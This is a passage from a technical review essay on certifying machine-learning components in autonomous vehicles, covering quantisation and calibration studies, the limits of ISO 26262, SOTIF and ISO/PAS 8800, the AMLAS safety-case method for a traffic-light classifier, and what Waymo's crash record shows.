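Rajendran and colleagues report no results. They describe the work as a position paper in their abstract, and the slides list evaluation criteria without measurements. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had already applied the general idea in *Trial without Error*, combining human oversight with a supervised learning system to prevent catastrophes during training, because constant human supervision was too expensive. The field has since grown, and *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) surveys several ways for people to take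 part, including adjusting the rewards a system learns from and supplying actions directly.

### What compression does to reliability

The network that runs in a vehicle often differs slightly from the one engineers trained and tested. Computers in cars and drones have limited memory and power, so engineers commonly use quantisation, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision. An eight-bit number can take only 256 values, whereas the usual 32-bit format allows billions. Engineers usually check that the network is still accurate after this rounding, but a safety monitor also depends on the network's confidence and its response to unfamiliar inputs.

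*Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), which Mraidha co-authored, examines how compression affects CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. One of its main measures is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Compression usually improved calibration in models trained on the original CLIP data, which tended to be underconfident, and worsened it in models trained on LAION, a public collection of web pictures, which tended to be overconfident. Calibration changed even when accuracy barely did, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

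*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, the enlarged version by Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports more than 700,000 evaluations, compared with 4,560 in the first version, and some conclusions changed. In the first version, a compressed model could lose accuracy and calibration yet get better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the larger study, accuracy and detection rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. Some of that correlation probably comes from including badly damaged models, which do poorly at everything, but it is still a good reason to distrust the earlier finding. The new title also overstates the results. About 40% of the runs at eight bits improved calibration, and only 8.5% improved both calibration and accuracy.

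Compressed models handled artificial noise and blur in pictures better. In one test, severe blur reduced an eight-bit model's accuracy by 30.7 percentage points, compared with 35.6 for a 16-bit version. But compressed models handled natural changes slightly worse, including the ImageNet-A pictures that U3DAL was meant to catch. They also relied more on misleading cues, such as the snow behind a wolf. Bouguerra and colleagues found that, with simple compression, their measure of this reliance rose by 2.6% with eight-bit weights and 12.5% with four-bit weights. A method that rotates the network's internal values before rounding them avoided the increase at eight bits, but not at four.

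Their explanation is that rounding obscures faint, detailed features while strong, broad ones survive. This helps when the detail is noise but hurts when the model needs it to answer correctly. On a distant traffic light, the detail might be the arrow that marks a signal as left-turn only. CLIP is not a traffic-light classifier, so the study did not show this effect, but engineers could test for it.

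On the poster, Bouguerra and colleagues report that the eight-bit model took 15.7 milliseconds, compared with 120.9 for the original, and was 118 megabytes instead of 302. Most of the speedup doesn't depend on using eight bits, since a 16-bit version running on the same optimised software took 22.7 milliseconds. They measured these figures on a desktop graphics card, so they may not carry over to the chips in a drone.

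Less is known about models that generate text about pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the link between quantisation and calibration largely unexplored. It compares a four-bit model of about 7.6 billion parameters with a 16-bit one of about 0.5 billion. The models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of quantisation.

A change in calibration directly affects methods such as U3DAL. If compression makes a network more confident, its entropy falls, and a threshold that engineers chose on the original network will flag different pictures on the compressed one. Engineers would need to set the thresholds and count the false alarms on the version that the vehicle will run.

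## Can existing standards and safety cases certify a learned component?

An assessor still has to fit such test results into a standard, but the software rules in ISO 26262 suit hand-written code. In a 2022 position paper on traffic lights, Rajendran and colleagues rejected end-to-end driving systems because they did not consider it feasible to certify the functional safety of these opaque models.

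Opacity alone cannot support this conclusion, because the traffic-light network in their own modular car is also opaque, as they acknowledge. They need another reason why a large opaque system is worse than a small opaque component, and earlier work on ISO 26262 provides one.

### What ISO 26262 expects of software

ISO 26262 organises development as a V. Engineers work down the left side from safety goals to requirements, design and code, then up the right side, testing each level against its specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that this process depends on a complete specification of every component. Nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian, which is a large part of why developers use machine learning to do it. They instead supply a training set, which, unlike a written rule, can cover only a finite number of cases.

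Reading the code and measuring how much of it the tests exercise are useful checks on ordinary software, but neither works well for a neural network. Most image classifiers perform the same sequence of calculations on every picture, so a single test picture can exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

Salay and colleagues checked the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software components. About 40% of them, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do not apply to machine learning at all. A longer report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), estimated how much each obstacle matters, giving more weight to the methods the standard recommends most strongly.

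| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

With a specification, engineers can keep nearly all their tests, but most other checks require someone who understands how the software works internally. The traffic-light classifier has only a partial specification, so it fares somewhat worse than the case in the second row. Both analyses predate the current edition of ISO 26262, from late 2018, so the exact percentages may have changed.

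The 2017 paper by Salay and colleagues also argues against end-to-end systems. ISO 26262 relies on dividing software into small components with a stable structure. An end-to-end network may develop internal parts that resemble a lane detector or a route planner during training, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. An assessor's analysis of one version may therefore not apply to the next. The paper recommends that the standard allow machine learning only within components. This is a good argument that end-to-end systems do not fit ISO 26262, but it leaves open whether other evidence could justify trusting them.

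### Working without a complete specification

Engineers can often specify part of what a component should do. Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. Where signals always show amber between green and red, a planner could distrust a classifier that reports a direct change from green to red. This check would not help at the wrong-lane junction, because the left-turn signal goes through its normal sequence.

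Engineers can also specify the data. The National Academies recommend stating how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary. They want a separate team to write its own data requirements for testing, partly because agreement between independent teams is a sign that the requirements are sound. The second team might well think of a case the first missed, such as junctions with two signals. But the committee found that engineers cannot check some assumptions before deployment. For example, they can test a novelty detector only on the unfamiliar objects they have collected, which may not resemble those the car will encounter.

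Mathematical proof can replace some testing. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier discusses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers can define its required behaviour mathematically and try to prove that a network meets the definition, although the calculations quickly become very large. For a network that processes camera images, they can instead prove that its answer stays the same under changes such as a shift in brightness within a set range. Terrier reports that CEA used both kinds of proof for a system that deals with broken anchor lines on offshore platforms. The brightness proof is weaker because a classifier that consistently reports the wrong lane's signal would pass.

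The National Academies contrast the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because the classifier dates from 2019 and its accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly, while safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour. But the gap is far too large to close with better training alone, so safeguards are needed outside the network. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports that George Pappas, who chaired the committee, called building such guardrails the most immediate challenge.

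### What SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 add

SOTIF fits learned components better because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains. The wrong-lane junction begins as unknown and unsafe. Testing can make it known, and a redesign or a narrower ODD can make it safe. The developers must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance no greater than with a competent human driver. However, Salay and Czarnecki noted when SOTIF was still a draft that it had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for developing software.

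A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, fills part of this gap. It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles and concentrates on machine learning, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its table of contents includes chapters on assurance arguments, safety requirements, datasets, testing and operation, with a section on approving a retrained system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), the specification also calls for links in both directions between safety requirements and dataset requirements. The trace from the red-light goal to the training pictures needs such links.

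ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of methods largely to developers and does not cover deep neural networks in detail. More seriously, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that users of the standard must already have converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It reports that no such conversion is available for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions but may ask a person to take over.

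To illustrate the conversion with invented numbers, suppose society tolerates one run red light per ten million miles, and the car meets a red light every two miles. The car may then run one red light in five million. If radar and other safeguards catch 99% of the classifier's dangerous errors, the classifier may make such an error at one red light in 50,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150,000 independent approaches to red lights without a single dangerous error. Without the safeguards, they would need 15 million. The 99% figure therefore matters as much as anything about the network and needs its own evidence, especially for conditions such as heavy rain that might affect the camera and the radar together.

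The standards work much better for some learned components than for others. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge. SOTIF is unnecessary there because the system has no complex sensors, and engineers can compare the estimate with a measured value. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and SOTIF incomplete for large language models in vehicles, where even a slow answer could delay steering.

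### Hazards below the lowest rating

Engineers may also skip the safety analysis of a learned component because its HARA rating is too low for any ASIL, so it needs only ordinary quality management (QM). Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that such components can still create SOTIF hazards.

Their example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a nearby ordinary road for the motorway and offers hands-free driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. But SOTIF requires a further look at the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rarely the situation occurs.

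The example supports their case for analysing QM components, but it does not show how dangerous this one is, because they assume the remaining risk is too high. Their proposed requirements also need work. One is for 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Elsewhere they specify five classifications per second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit allows 1,800 errors in the time that the other limit allows one. At 100 km/h, even one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. Their example of a safety target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so other safeguards would have to make 999 of every 1,000 errors harmless.

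### Building a safety case with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network that detects stop signs.

In the first stage, scoping, engineers describe the component, the vehicle and the operating environment, and work out what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. A 5% miss rate is less risky than it sounds because each sign appears in many frames. If misses were independent, the network would miss ten frames in a row about once in ten trillion attempts, but in practice low sun could easily make it miss all ten.

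In the second stage, engineers turn this into requirements they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, and require at least 0.90. A combined score can hide a poor result on the most dangerous error, so a traffic-light classifier should have a separate limit for red reported as green. The model must also reach the required score in varied rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

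The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the developers of a British car have pictures from Germany, so they remove those with signs that do not exist in Britain. They also add synthetic pictures of heavy rain because too few of the originals show it. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The listed conditions have 1,728 possible combinations, and the developers must have pictures of every realistic one.

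In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and select a model that balances misses against false alarms. In the fifth, they hand it over for independent verification on pictures they have not used, which deliberately over-represent difficult cases. Engineers can also calculate how much fog the model tolerates before its score falls below the limit. The last stage, deployment, includes repeating the tests on the vehicle's own computer, where lower-precision numbers may have changed the model's behaviour, and planning how to monitor the model in use.

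For the traffic-light classifier, part of the resulting safety case might look like this, using the invented error rates from above:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | With its safeguards, the car meets the red-light goal if the classifier makes a dangerous error at no more than one red light in 50,000 | Hazard analysis, risk calculation and tests of the radar |
| Requirements | The limit on reporting red as green covers all weather and junction types in the ODD | Expert review and simulation |
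| Data | The pictures include junctions with conflicting signals, and the labels identify the governing one | Counts by junction type and a check of the labels |
| Learning | Developers did not accept more dangerous errors to gain overall accuracy | Development log and internal tests |
| Verification | The classifier meets the limit on approaches its developers never saw | Independent test on 150,000 approaches |
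| Deployment | The compressed version also meets the limit, and a monitor detects departures from the ODD | Tests on the car's computer, with the monitor's false alarm rate |

The criticality scores from the position paper could help engineers choose pictures for the data claim, and U3DAL could serve as one of the monitors, but neither has the results to support that use yet.

An assessor can challenge any row without understanding every number in the network. The first row is the most fragile. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the earlier safety analysis identified the right requirements. If that analysis missed junctions with two signals, even an excellent test result would provide no evidence about them. In Assurance 2.0, an approach described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers record defeaters, which are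 reasons a claim might be false. That should make them look harder for omissions, but someone still has to think of each one.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alert and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Hawkins, who helped develop AMLAS, is first author of the wildfire study. Paterson and colleagues describe the braking study as independent, so it is better evidence that engineers outside York can follow the method. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how effective AMLAS is, and they list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements as open questions.

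### When the system or its setting changes

A safety case can also become outdated. When developers applied AMLAS to software for diagnosing prostate cancer, a new hazard emerged during deployment. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers revisited the original hazard analysis.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that this problem is much worse for generative AI. Developers may discover a model's abilities only after training it, often have no agreed correct answer to test against, and may depend on another company that changes the model without notice. Their templates therefore allow claims such as "no worse than the existing system" and link the safety case to continuing measurements. A safety case is easier to make for a traffic-light classifier, because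 its job is narrow, each signal has a true colour, and the car maker can control updates. A car maker that put a general-purpose model in charge of driving would lose most of these advantages.

Mraidha has also taken part in two European projects on assurance in medicine. MedSecurance covers connected medical devices, where a cyberattack can injure a patient, so the safety case has to include evidence about security. INSAFEDARE is about assuring the data, including synthetic data, that regulators use to assess medical products. Car makers have a similar problem with synthetic images of rain. If the images lack the reflections of a real wet road, a classifier that passes the test could still fail in real rain.

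### Terrier's case for regulation

Terrier, Mraidha's colleague and co-author, argues that certification needs regulation and standards partly because machine learning breaks the usual traceability. Engineers can justify each value in a conventional program by pointing to the requirement behind it, but Terrier says that even a neural network's training settings generally can't be traced to a requirement. This removes the usual basis for certification, and Terrier welcomes the European Union's AI Act as a foundation for a new one. Terrier's essay also describes the operational design domain (ODD) as key to specifying AI systems and cites the 2022 paper on hazard identification that Mraidha co-wrote.

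Part of Terrier's argument is true by definition, since an assessor cannot certify a product without something to certify it against. A common standard would also stop each company from deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable. But legislators cannot solve the technical problem by requiring evidence that nobody knows how to produce. The National Academies take a similar view to Terrier's, finding that guidance has progressed but that safety-critical uses still need new standards, regulations and testing methods. Their report covers knowledge up to the end of 2024, when ISO/PAS 8800 had only just appeared.

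### What a driving record can show

Most of the evidence so far concerns how engineers developed and tested a system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, also has a long record on public roads. According to the company's own analysis, reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. However, on 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

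The two facts are compatible. The crash figure measures the harm the whole car causes in real traffic, which no safety case can measure before launch. It is strong evidence about ordinary driving where Waymo operates, though it depends on a fair choice of human drivers for comparison. But a serious weakness in one unusual situation can have little effect on an average over millions of miles. The closure incidents injured nobody, so they do not count in the injury statistics.

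Even 270 million miles without a fatal crash are too few to show that a fleet has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The fleet's true rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles, at 95% confidence, which is about the same.

Process evidence is better suited to the construction closure. Engineers can list closures as a hazard, write a requirement to stay out of them, and test the car on many layouts before it carries passengers. An assessor cannot tell from the incidents alone whether Waymo's engineers overlooked the hazard, tested for it too little, or built a safeguard that failed, and would need the company's safety case and test records.

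A driving record is also the best available reply to the claim about end-to-end systems, because people can count a car's crashes without looking inside its network. But a maker can build up such a record only by first exposing the public to the car. Retraining can also rearrange an end-to-end network, so the maker would have to show that miles driven with an old version are still good evidence about the new one.
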